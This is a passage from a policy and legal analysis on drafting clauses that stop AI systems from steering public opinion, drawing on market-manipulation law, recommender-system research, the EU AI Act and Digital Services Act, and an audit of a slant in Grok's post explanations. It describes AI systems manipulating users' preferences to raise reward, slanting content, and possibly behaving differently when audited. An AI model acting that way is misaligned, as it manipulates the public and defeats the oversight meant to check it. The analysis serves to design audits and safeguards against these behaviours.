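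The test can miss a system that chooses a rule for its effect and then applies it consistently. A clerk who knows that the park's supporters will send in two designs and the car park's supporters one can adopt the rule "list every design we receive". Swapping the labels wouldn't expose him, since he would follow the same rule either way. An investigator has to ask how he chose the rule as well as how he applied it. She has to compare it with other rules he could reasonably have used, because the unavoidability argument is right that there is no way to present the options without some arrangement.

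### A precedent in market law

Lawyers have long faced this problem with prices. A market price is a collective result that no single trader is supposed to set, and a trader can distort it without deceiving anyone. Suppose a city's warehouses hold 100 loads of wheat that sellers can use to meet their contracts. A trader quietly buys 90 of them, and also holds contracts that entitle him to 60 more at the end of the month. The people who owe him that wheat can find only ten loads from other sellers. For the other 50, they have to buy from him or pay him to cancel the contracts, so he can charge $8 a bushel when wheat costs $5 everywhere else. This is called a corner, and it works even if everyone understands it by the end, as the disclosed vote does.

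Under the traditional American test for manipulating commodity prices, the regulator must prove that the accused could influence the price, that an artificial price existed, that the accused caused it, and that the accused specifically intended to cause it. The regulator does not have to prove that a victim believed something false. The term "artificial price" is of interest to a drafter because it contains the baseline. Courts usually explain it as a price that does not reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand, so they must decide which forces are legitimate.

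Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation also uses the idea. It covers trades, orders and other behaviour that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secure a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". The authorities need to prove only that these effects were likely, not that the price moved, and this part of the article does not mention intent. A trader has a defence if she shows that her reasons were legitimate and that she followed a market practice the authorities had accepted. A separate provision covers people who secure a dominant position over supply or demand and thereby fix prices or create other unfair trading conditions, which describes the wheat trader quite well.

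Daniel Fischel and David Ross (1991), in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?*, argued that "manipulation" has no objective definition. An investor who buys a million shares because she thinks the company will do well raises the price just as much as a trader who makes the same purchase in order to raise it. On their view, only the reasons differ, so calling the second price artificial merely repeats the accusation about the trader's intent. Fischel and Ross thought that the law should treat fictitious trades as fraud and should not prohibit real trades as manipulation. They added that manipulation by real trades tends to defeat itself, because a trader who raises the price by buying lowers it again by selling.

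In answer to the last point, an AI system could slant its answers and accept losing users if it gained more from the policy that followed. Steve Thel's *$850,000 in Six Minutes* (1994) showed how a trader can lose money on shares and still profit if something else he owns depends on their price. Suppose he loses $10,000 by buying shares just before the market closes and selling them the next day, but his purchases raise the closing price by $1. If he also holds a contract that pays him according to that price on a million shares, he gains $1 million on the contract and makes $990,000 overall.

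The objection about definition is harder to answer, and a court has since accepted something like it. In *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), the American regulator accused a trading firm of placing bids to raise the official price of an interest rate contract. The firm thought the contract was underpriced. The regulator argued in effect that the price was artificial because the firm had meant to influence it. The judge replied that this would remove one of the four parts of the test. He found no artificial price and ruled for the firm. The argument that 0.543 is an artificial level of opinion because the company wanted it would fail for the same reason.

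One reply is to look at what produced the price instead of its level. In the wheat example, an investigator can compare the price with prices in other cities and for later months, and can see wheat rushing into the city and leaving again when the contracts expire. *Detecting Manipulation in Futures Markets*, by the economist Craig Pirrong (2004), applies this kind of evidence to an episode in the soybean market. Another reply is based on what prices are for. In *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, Albert Kyle and S. Viswanathan (2008) would reserve the term for schemes that both make prices less accurate as signals and make it harder for others to trade. Neither reply gives a definition that covers every case, but corners at least have features that ordinary large purchases lack.

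Market law therefore shows that an offence can protect a collective result without requiring that any individual was deceived. People broadly agree that prices should reflect supply and demand, and the price of wheat in the next city gives a rough idea of what a manipulated price should have been. They also broadly agree that election results should reflect voters' choices. The analogy is weaker for public opinion. There is no agreed account of what opinion on gun control, for example, ought to reflect, so a clause about opinion can borrow market law's idea of forbidden methods much more safely than its idea of an artificial level.

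### Technical proposals and what followed

Computer scientists faced the same problem when they tried to stop recommender systems, which choose the posts or products that users see, from changing what users want. A system rewarded for every click over several months can increase its total reward by making users' tastes easier to satisfy.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed listing some "safe shifts" in preferences and penalising a system for departing from them. One baseline was the preferences people started with, and the other was the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations were random. The paper used random recommendations as a stand-in for its ideal comparison, a user who could see and digest everything available. It measured the departure as how much a user valued what she chose,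 minus how much she would have valued it with the safe preferences. If she now rates a video 8 and would have rated it 3, the difference of 5 counts against the system.

In their simulation, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement and pushed users' tastes into one narrow region. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28. The same choices scored 6.21 by users' initial preferences, up from −0.08, and 4.57 by their preferences under random recommendations, up from −1.09. This shows that a penalty can hold a system near a chosen baseline while reducing engagement by about 30 percent. It gives no reason to think that the baseline was good, because the researchers trained the system on the scores they then reported. The users were also simulated, in a setting built so that changing their tastes would increase engagement.

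Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to remove the motive for influence instead of limiting the amount of influence. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what they want for it and deliberate action there can easily do harm. Their examples include political beliefs and market prices. A designer might know which price she wanted, but the law might forbid her to reward a system for producing it.

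Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour. In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream. The long way is worth 1 because the ice cream melts, and the short way is worth 10 but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent trained with the new method goes the long way. It gets no credit for clearing the path because its score assumes the person is still there. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. If the method were applied to readers' opinions, an editor could respond to what readers think but would gain nothing by changing it.

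The default behaviour is another baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a trusted policy, a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or its present state. In their simulated recommender, all three slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing a system's incentive to influence the delicate part is therefore not enough unless that part is "stable", meaning that undirected actions seldom harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, though they say stability is hard to prove. The post editor gives reason to doubt that these beliefs are stable, since its slant can shift a whole population without any person or system intending it.

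Carroll and Foote's 2024 paper compared eight objectives that a designer might give a system whose users' preferences can change. Each either permitted influence that seemed plainly bad or was so cautious that the system could hardly act. Using the preferences people would have had without the system did not solve the problem. Suppose Derek has always wanted to be a poet but never tries. An assistant designed to serve that ambition would push him into writing, although he would hate the life once he had it. The most cautious objective required the system to be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences a person might come to have. In several examples, only doing nothing met this standard. It would be even harder to meet for an electorate, because almost any way of arranging a ballot or a newsfeed leaves somebody worse off.

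In 2026, Kanwal and Tran wrote the limit as a formula. At each moment, the gap between preferences under the system and under the baseline has to stay below a maximum, and the sum of the gaps over time has to stay within a budget. A gap of 0.06 that lasts 100 days uses as much of the budget as a gap of 0.6 that lasts ten, so small changes that persist also count. The formula makes the comparison precise but doesn't specify the baseline, so a drafter still has to choose one. Kanwal and Tran say that minimal intervention may be right in some settings and that in education the comparison might be with a human tutor. They leave the case of many people influencing one another to later work.

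### Writing the baseline into the agreement

If there is no baseline to discover, the parties can write one. A clause might read: "In the decisions listed in Annex A, the system shall not do any of the following, compared with the arrangement in Annex B: change the options people can readily find or the order in which they vote on them; reduce the number of independently controlled sources that reach them; or weaken their power to detect and undo the system's changes." Annex B would describe an actual procedure, such as taking proposals in the order they arrive, and set a date for reviewing the annex.

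An adjudicator could then decide the disclosed vote easily. If Annex B says that proposals come up in order of arrival, a chair who picks another order has breached the clause, even if she announces her reasons. The adjudicator doesn't have to find that she manipulated Ann, Ben or Cara, or work out which option was the natural winner. The post editor breaches the clause if it passes so many people's posts through one system that the number of independent sources falls. The honest leaflet that persuades 20 percent of voters doesn't breach it unless the leaflet crowds out other sources. A drafter who objects to the leaflet because it concentrates power would have to add a limit on the system's reach.

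The clause depends on Annex B, and a far more capable system may find a channel that the annex doesn't mention. The parties also have to decide who approves the arrangement. One suggestion comes from a debate about nudges that Carroll and Foote's paper reviews. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have changed her judgement, and asks that she approve of it both before and after. The public could likewise vote on the arrangement before the system starts work and again after a trial period, and the arrangement would lapse unless it won both votes. Even if the system could sway the second vote, the arrangement would still need to have won the first. This protects people only if the first vote takes place before they rely on the system for information about what they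 are voting on.

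## Writing the fault test, the threshold and the exceptions

Once the public has approved an arrangement, an adjudicator can tell when a system has departed from it, but the departure may be an accident. If a server fails and a committee receives its proposals in the wrong order, few people would call that a breach, especially if the order made no difference to the vote. The drafter still has to write a fault element, which states what must be true of the influencer for there to be a breach, and decide how large an effect must be to count and which kinds of influence to exempt.

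### What the influencer must have done wrong

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists four ideas that definitions of manipulation by AI systems draw on: the system's incentives, its intent, how covert its influence is, and harm. Incentive and intent are possible fault elements. A drafter could also use knowledge or carelessness, or require no fault, so that the effect alone is a breach.

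The "Explain this post" button on X, which has the language model Grok add context to other people's posts, is a good case for comparing them. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt the feature from X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. This produced 1,170 claims, which another language model classified. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35 percent supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. Most of the claims about pro-life posts were supportive and only 4 percent were opposed, so the gap in support was about 24 percentage points. About 20 of those points came from a single instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". The audit is limited because the posts date from 2016 and cover one topic. But suppose the slant is real and shifts readers' opinions.

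Intent fits ordinary ideas of blame best and excludes accidents. But it is the hardest element to prove, because the line about mainstream narratives doesn't mention abortion, and outsiders can't know what its writer wanted. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a court could infer an AI system's intent from the aims of its designers, its users or the product itself, or ask instead whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence. An agreement with the system, however, concerns what the system itself intended.

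Carroll and colleagues review a definition by Henry Ashton that makes this question more precise. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A model that edits one post at a time and never sees an opinion poll doesn't meet the second condition, however strongly it slants the posts. To check the third and fourth, an investigator needs to know what the system predicts and values, which is hard to determine for a language model. She can get some evidence from its behaviour. For example, if she tells it that its readers tend to turn against whatever a post recommends, and it then starts slanting posts the other way, it is probably aiming at the readers' opinions.

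Knowledge is easier to prove, because an investigator can send the company an audit and note the date. But if only knowledge counts, a company is better off never running an audit. The test would also cover too much when applied to a far more capable system, which may foresee the effects of almost everything it does. Suppose the system knows that publishing accurate unemployment figures will lose the government two percent of the vote, and that withholding them will prevent that loss. If knowing the effect were enough for a breach, the system would commit one whether or not it published the figures.

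Carelessness here means failing to check for an effect that a reasonable test would have revealed. Klenk uses the word differently, for an influencer who doesn't care whether his method shows people any reasons. A court judges whether a doctor was careless by asking what a competent doctor would have done, but there is no comparable system against which to judge one far more capable than any other, so the agreement has to list the tests. These can need fairly little data if they measure the system's output instead of the public's opinions. Suppose an editor tilts posts by an average of 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1, and single edits typically vary by 0.15 around that average. About 8 × 0.15² / 0.02², or 450 posts, would usually be enough to detect the tilt, whereas detecting a small change in people's behavior can require more than 20,000 people.

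An incentive exists if influencing people increases the reward a system receives in training. Carroll and colleagues describe how to find one by drawing a diagram of the training process. If a feed makes a reader angrier, her anger makes her click more, and the developer rewards clicks, then one path from the system's actions to its reward runs through her state of mind. An investigator needs the training records to draw the diagram, but she doesn't need to know how the system reasons internally. She should also look at how the company chooses between versions. A company that keeps whichever version earns the most can end up with one that influences people over months, even if it trained every version only on immediate clicks.

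However, an incentive to influence people is poor evidence of wrongdoing. A system may never act on it, and a model can learn manipulation from novels without one. Some systems should also have such an incentive. For instance, a program that chooses maths exercises is rewarded for changing what students believe. Developers create the incentive, so it would make more sense for them to promise not to reward a system for shifting public opinion than for the system to promise that it wasn't trained that way.

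A rule based on effect alone requires no knowledge of the system, but it does require proof that opinion moved relative to the baseline, which is often the hardest fact to establish. It would also punish pure accidents, such as a single odd action by a system that is still exploring what works.

| Fault element | What an investigator must find out | Does it cover "Explain this post"? |
|---|---|---|
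| Intent | What the system, or whoever instructed it, was aiming at | Unproven |
| Knowledge | What they had learned or could predict | Yes, once the company knows about the slant |
| Carelessness | Which tests they ran, and what the listed tests would have shown | Yes, if nobody ran the tests |
| Training incentive | What the developer rewarded | Only if the reward depended on readers' opinions |
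| Effect alone | Whether opinion moved | Unproven, because nobody has measured the readers |

A combination seems to work best. The system breaches the clause if it aimed at the effect, failed to run the listed tests, or ignored their results. If the effect occurs without any of these faults, the system must report and undo it but has not breached the clause.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

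Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act looks more like a rule against steering groups than any other existing law. It forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose objective or effect is to distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". But the technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

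The word "purposefully" seems to require intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed interpreting the word, as used in an earlier draft of the Act, through a system's incentives, its intent and the covertness of its influence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) interpret it more broadly. They cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data without any human intending it to, and cite Carroll and colleagues on how this can happen. A provider is not liable for merely incidental manipulation if it took appropriate precautions. This approach is close to the combination above, and a drafter could copy it.

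The remaining conditions are much less useful for addressing collective steering. According to the guidelines, authorities should normally ask how a technique affects the average individual in the group, and a minor influence is not enough. In the campaign that switches 0.2 percent of 10 million voters, 20,000 people change their votes, but the average voter hardly notices anything. The European Commission treats the number of people affected and cumulative effects as relevant to whether harm is significant, but says the individual effects should always be material and significant.

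The harm condition excludes some deception. The main harms in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and wider harm to society can make these worse. The inverted music chart deceives every visitor, but nobody suffers significant harm from hearing a mediocre song. The guidelines list a music platform that infers its users' moods and recommends songs to match as an example unlikely to do significant harm. The disclosed committee vote falls outside the article because it doesn't impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

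The Commission gives the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the prohibitions in Article 5 narrowly. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An agreement can have a broader rule if its first remedy is to undo the change.

### Duties to look for risks

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create, but it doesn't forbid steering. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and the assessment must consider the design of recommendation algorithms. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable measures against the risks they identify.

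This approach avoids several of the drafter's problems, because nobody has to prove intent or find a victim, and a platform has to consider risks before anything has gone wrong. But the platform makes the first assessment itself, and the law doesn't define a "negative" effect on civic discourse. A platform could gradually move opinion on gun control and still honestly report no negative effect, on the grounds that debate was livelier than ever.

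The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with populations more directly. Developers who sign it have to assess systemic risks including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The reference to large populations is worth copying. But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a plan, so the description doesn't fit an accidental slant in a post editor well. It also doesn't obviously cover someone who changes a voting order without persuading anybody.

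### Whether the law leaves a gap

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that slanting users' posts is a problem but still legal in the EU. They wrongly describe the AI Act as not yet in force. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, lists it as in force, and a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, gives the date as 1 August 2024.

The Act's duties apply in stages. The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The transparency duties in Article 50 followed on 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on the same date, according to EUbusiness. Amendments made in July 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, including those meant to influence elections, until December 2027.

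Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that a slanted post editor creates a "systemic risk", which developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce under Article 55. They cite examples such as illegal, false or discriminatory content, but these come from an explanatory passage, and the definition itself is broader. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole, so a slant doesn't have to be false to qualify. However, the definition also requires the risk to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This supports Tsirtsis and colleagues' conclusion, because they found slants in small models that anyone can download.

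Their argument is stronger for the high-risk category, which covers systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum". The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including what it specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider that never mentions elections can therefore expect its post editor to stay out of the category. This is a good reason not to base a fault element on a system's official purpose.

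For the Digital Services Act, they say that further research has to show that slanted posts cause harm, and that even then judges might not treat the slant as a systemic risk. This may slightly underestimate the law, since a platform has to assess foreseeable effects as well as proven ones. But the duty to assess a slant doesn't oblige the platform to remove it. The main text of their legal analysis leaves out Article 5(1)(a). Including it wouldn't have changed the result, because its conditions about informed decisions and significant harm exclude most slanted posts. So they are right that there is a gap, though one of their reasons is mistaken.

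### What developers tell their own models

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 warns that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives and to help people reason for themselves. This is sensible guidance for a model, but an adjudicator couldn't apply it, because it sets neither a baseline nor a size at which a nudge becomes a breach.

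OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or omitted viewpoints. That covers a deliberately slanted newsfeed but not an accidental slant. The Spec also tells models not to help with political manipulation that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group, while allowing political content for broad audiences. This is a reasonable way to limit personalised propaganda, but a term on collective steering that copied it would leave out the untargeted influence it is supposed to cover.

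### How large an effect has to be

The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention offers a model for the threshold. It forbids states to use changes in the natural environment as a weapon, for example by causing floods or redirecting storms, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded that they took "widespread" to mean an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" to mean a period of months or about a season, and "severe" to mean serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

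The word "or" means that meeting one of the convention's criteria is enough. In the same year, an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibited methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment, and many of its negotiators took "long-term" to mean decades. A hostile state that artificially flooded 500 square kilometres for one season would breach the convention but probably not the protocol.

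The negotiators of the convention stated that their definitions apply only to that treaty, and square kilometres are no use for measuring public opinion anyway. A term on steering could define the three words as follows:

- *Widespread:* the effect reaches at least one in twenty members of the group.
- *Long-lasting:* it is still measurable three months after the system stops.
- *Severe:* it changes a result, or would have changed a result as close as the closest tenth of comparable past decisions.

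Because "widespread" is defined by a share of the group, it covers a committee of three as well as an electorate of 10 million. "Long-lasting" would cover an effect like the one on X, where people who had used the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found through it. The definition of "severe" removes most of the luck that comes with a rule that protects outcomes. Suppose a tenth of a country's past elections had margins below 1.5 percentage points. A system that secretly moves the margin by 2 points has had a severe effect, whether the leading candidate was 1 point ahead or 15.

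A system that changed the typeface on every ballot would reach all the voters without steering any of them, so the clause should count only effects that favour one result over another. The parties would have to negotiate the figures of one in twenty, three months and a closest tenth. If they left the clause's terms undefined, they would probably not argue about the meaning until one side had lost an election.

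### What the clause must leave alone

A capable system that could never affect public opinion would have to stay silent, so the clause needs exceptions.

The first exception is for open argument. The system may say what it thinks and why, if it identifies itself. It must offer an argument as well as be open about its aim. An example by Moti Gorin in Klenk's paper shows the difference. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and praises its pleasures, without hiding that he wants her to relapse. He is open about his aim, but few people would call this arguing.

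There needs to be an exception for accurate information, even when it changes how people vote. The exception shouldn't cover how true items are chosen and ordered, or it would permit the town clerk to put twenty true stories in a slanted order. EU consumer law makes a similar distinction. As the European Commission notes in its guidelines, the EU's highest court has held that accurate information can still mislead people if a company presents it in a way that distorts their decisions.

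The clause must also allow people to ask for advice. Carroll and colleagues mention a user who asks a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics, and the Commission's guidelines allow even subliminal techniques in a language course if the learner freely agrees to them. Such consent covers only influence on the person who gives it and doesn't extend to the people who read what she writes.

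Defaults need an exception too, because somebody has to decide what happens to people who do nothing. The exception should apply if a public body accountable to the people affected adopted the default knowing how many of them were likely to keep it. If the body didn't have to know this, a system could bring about its intended result by recommending a default that a town council approves as a formality.

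A drafter may want to add an exception for influence that does people good. The Commission's guidelines come close to one by including a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking among their examples of systems unlikely to do significant harm. Allowing a system to steer a whole population for the population's own good is much riskier, because the system would decide what counts as good. If the benefits are clear, the system can argue openly for the change or ask a public body to authorise it.

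### A specimen clause

The following text is only an illustration. It keeps the protected objects and the baseline from the earlier draft, and adds slanted messages, the fault element, the threshold and the exceptions.

> (1) In the decisions and public debates listed in Annex A, the system must not, compared with the arrangement in Annex B, (a) change the options people can readily find or the order in which they vote on them; (b) reduce the number of independently controlled sources that reach them; (c) slant the messages they send one another; or (d) weaken their power to detect and undo its changes. (2) The system breaches clause 1 if the change has, or is likely to have, a widespread, long-lasting or severe effect in favour of one result, and the system made the change for that effect, failed to run the tests in Annex C, or ignored their results. (3) If such an effect occurs without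 any of these faults, the system must report it and restore the arrangement in Annex B. (4) The system may argue openly for a view and give its reasons, provide accurate information, give help that a person has requested, and apply a default that an accountable public body adopted knowing its likely effect.

To apply the clause to the four test cases, suppose an AI system takes the place of the chair, the city, the website owner and the company behind the post editor.

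In the ordered vote, the system departs from the order of arrival in Annex B to make A win. It affects all three members and deliberately changes the result, so it breaches the clause whether or not it announces its plan. The exception for open argument would let it tell the committee why A is the best option, but not rearrange the votes.

Whether the default breaches the clause depends on what the city council knew. If the system gave the council its forecast that most households would stay on the clean tariff, and the council adopted the default for that reason, there is no breach. If the system chose the default itself, or withheld its forecast from the council, paragraph 4 doesn't apply and the change breaches the clause. Some people will object that the households should also have known why the city chose the default, and a drafter who agrees can require the council to tell everyone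 affected.

The inverted chart probably isn't a breach, because the parties are unlikely to include pop songs in Annex A. This isn't a serious failure, because an ordinary rule against deception already covers the chart. The clause would apply if the system inverted a parliament website's ranking of citizens' petitions by popularity.

The clause gives the wrong result for the post editor. If the system deliberately slants millions of posts towards one side of a debate listed in Annex A, its conduct meets every condition in paragraphs 1 and 2. But paragraph 4 permits this conduct, because each writer clicked "Improve my post" and approved the result, so the system has given help that a person requested.

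The drafter can repair this by adding a sentence to paragraph 4: "Requested help does not include a lean towards one side that remains when the system gives the same help to equal numbers of people on each side." An investigator could test an editor with one post at 0.3 and another at 0.7. The editor from the earlier example, which moves posts a tenth of the way towards 0.7, would move them to 0.34 and 0.70. The average rises from 0.50 to 0.52, and neither writer asked for that. An editor that makes people's arguments more forceful might move them to 0.26 and 0.74. The average stays at 0.50, so the exception still covers that editor. With real posts, the investigator would need a few hundred from each side.

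With this sentence added, a deliberate slant is a breach. An accidental slant is also a breach if the system never ran the tests in Annex C or ignored their results. If the system ran the tests properly and they missed the slant, it only has to report and correct the slant once somebody finds it.

The repair also creates a problem when one side makes more factual mistakes on a question. An editor that corrects mistakes will then lean towards the other side, and the system will have to rely on the exception for accurate information. The parties may then disagree about which corrections were accurate. The forceful editor also pushes the two sides further apart, so parties who want to prevent that need a test in Annex C for the gap between the sides as well as the average.

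## Checking compliance and deciding who may complain

The tests in Annex C can show that an editor slants posts, but not how the posts affect the public. In an ordinary fraud case, the victim supplies much of the evidence. A house buyer, for example, can produce the seller's letter and say she would not have bought the house if she had known about the damp. A voter whom a system has helped to steer cannot supply such evidence, because she can truthfully say only that she read the news and chose the candidate she liked.

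The investigator also has only one society to observe. Music Lab ran the same market in eight separate worlds, but a country holds each election only once. Polls from before and after the system's arrival will differ for many reasons, including prices, scandals and wars. Even if a result looks suspicious, the investigator can infer little from it about the method used. In the simulations by He and colleagues, a few very active AI agents could have the same effect as many moderately active ones, and each account could look normal.

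### Holding some people back

A randomised holdout provides the missing comparison. The operator keeps a randomly chosen part of the population on the arrangement in Annex B while everyone else uses the system, and the investigator later asks both groups the same questions.

Suppose about half the population supports a proposal and the investigator wants to detect a change of one percentage point. She accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if the system has no effect, and she wants an 80 percent chance of noticing the change if it is real. The rule of thumb given earlier rounds off this formula for the number of people in each group:

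*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.01, *n* is about 39,200.

This formula is accurate only if treating one person doesn't affect another person's answer. But people talk to each other, so some of the system's influence reaches the holdout. In the earlier example, an editor that moved posts a tenth of the way towards 0.7 raised average opinion from 0.48 to 0.543. Suppose a random 5 percent of readers see their friends' posts unedited. Their friends have been reading edited posts, so the holdout's average still rises, to about 0.528. Everyone else's rises to about 0.541. The investigator would report an effect of 0.013, about a fifth of the real effect.

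She would do even worse if she withheld the editor from a random group of writers. In that model the editor changes readers' minds, and both groups of writers read the same mixture of posts. So the expected difference in opinion between the groups is zero, however far the whole population has moved.

Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If an assistant recommends a shop that has only 100 bicycles, every bicycle the assistant's users buy is one fewer for the holdout group. The two groups' purchases then differ even though the recommendation hasn't changed total sales.

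To capture influence that passes between people, the investigator can randomise whole communities, so that most friends are in the same group. This takes many more people, because neighbours resemble each other, so a thousand people from one town provide less information than a thousand from across the country. The intra-community correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between communities. With communities of *m* people, the number of people required rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If *m* is 1,000 and ρ is 0.01, the factor is 10.99, so she needs about 431,000 people, or 431 communities, in each group.

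| Change to detect | People per group, if she randomises individuals | Communities of 1,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 17 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 108 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 431 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 | 1,725 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 means that support already varies between towns with a standard deviation of five points. Choosing bigger towns hardly helps, because she would need about 392 towns per group to detect a one-point change even if she could interview unlimited numbers of people in each. Knowing how each town last voted helps much more. If that vote predicts 80 percent of the variation between towns, about 117 towns per group are enough.

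People in real towns also read posts from other towns, so some spillover remains. Hundreds of communities would have to go without a useful system, perhaps for years. An agreement would have to set up the holdout before people came to depend on the system, because few towns would volunteer to give it up later.

### Auditing the design

An auditor can learn a lot without measuring anyone's opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited X's "Explain this post" button using 78 posts about abortion from an existing collection, half on each side. They used only posts that were still online, and only one per account so that no prolific user could dominate the sample.

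The researchers sent Grok X's instructions with each post's address filled in, and turned on web search and X search. They collected five answers per post, each containing three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, used five examples of each label to classify every claim as in favour, neutral or against.

Grok's claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The gap, which the researchers call the support bias, was 24 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 9 to 38. A tool that agreed with every post, or with none, would have no such gap. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts more often than pro-life ones, by 4 points. The interval for the support bias is wide because 15 claims about the same post resemble each other. If the claims had been independent, it would have run from roughly 18 to 30 points.

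To find the cause, the researchers repeated the procedure four times, each time leaving out one of the four guidelines for a good answer. Including the instruction to challenge mainstream narratives raised the support bias by 20 points (interval 11 to 28) and the bias in contradictions by 5. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant. The first guideline, which asks for context and backstory, made the claims more neutral, and the fourth, on scientific studies, made them less neutral, but neither had such a lopsided effect.

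Removing one instruction at a time supports a causal claim because everything else, including the posts and the labelling model, stays the same. The gap between the two sides shrank when one instruction was removed, and differences in the posts or labelling errors can't easily explain that change. They could still produce a gap, since the pro-life posts may have been easier to agree with, or GPT-5.4 may have been too quick to label claims pro-life.

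The method can miss overlapping causes. If either of two instructions were enough to produce a slant, removing only one would change nothing, and an auditor might clear both. To rule this out with four guidelines, she would have to test all 16 combinations instead of five. She also cannot delete a slant that comes from a model's training, although she can measure it.

The audit was possible because X had published its instructions, but an operator could publish one set and use another. A product can also behave differently when somebody tests it. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An auditor of an AI system should collect answers that ordinary users received and compare them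 with the answers to her own tests.

### Keeping records

Records help an investigator tell a deliberate slant from an accidental one. The operator should record what it rewarded in training, every change to the system's instructions or ranking, who approved each change, and the results of its own tests. An investigator could then find, for example, that a team knew in March that a new ranking favoured one party but still released it in April.

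Dates also help to measure effects. If an operator introduces a change in different regions in a random order, the regions still waiting serve as a temporary control group. Companies already run randomised trials of new features, so an investigator who obtained the results might not need to run her own.

An outside body should receive each record when the operator makes it. Investigators can then detect later alterations by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from files. This check can't show that a record was false from the start, or uncover a purpose that nobody wrote down. A team that wanted to help one party could describe its change as "improving relevance". If the AI system itself wrote the record, the investigator would have to trust the system she was checking.

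### What researchers have obtained under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some of this information from the largest platforms and search engines. Paragraph 12 covers public data, such as posts and likes. Paragraph 4 covers internal data and requires approval from a national regulator. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* gives two examples of internal data that an investigator of steering would want: what individual users saw, and the results of tests on algorithms. According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page by the Croatian regulator HAKOM, the detailed rules also require documentation that includes change logs.

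Researchers have been able to apply for access to internal data since October 2025. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Regulators had not yet approved any by September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Bruns's notes on a talk Katrin Weller gave that month.

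One of the rejected applications concerned the kind of question that a term on steering would raise. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an attempt to study whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on the day the portal opened and were refused about 80 working days (16 weeks) later, a delay longer than many election campaigns. Their application failed five of seven requirements, including proof that they were researchers, because they had submitted documents in the wrong language. They accept much of the blame and think that access to such sensitive data should require strict safeguards.

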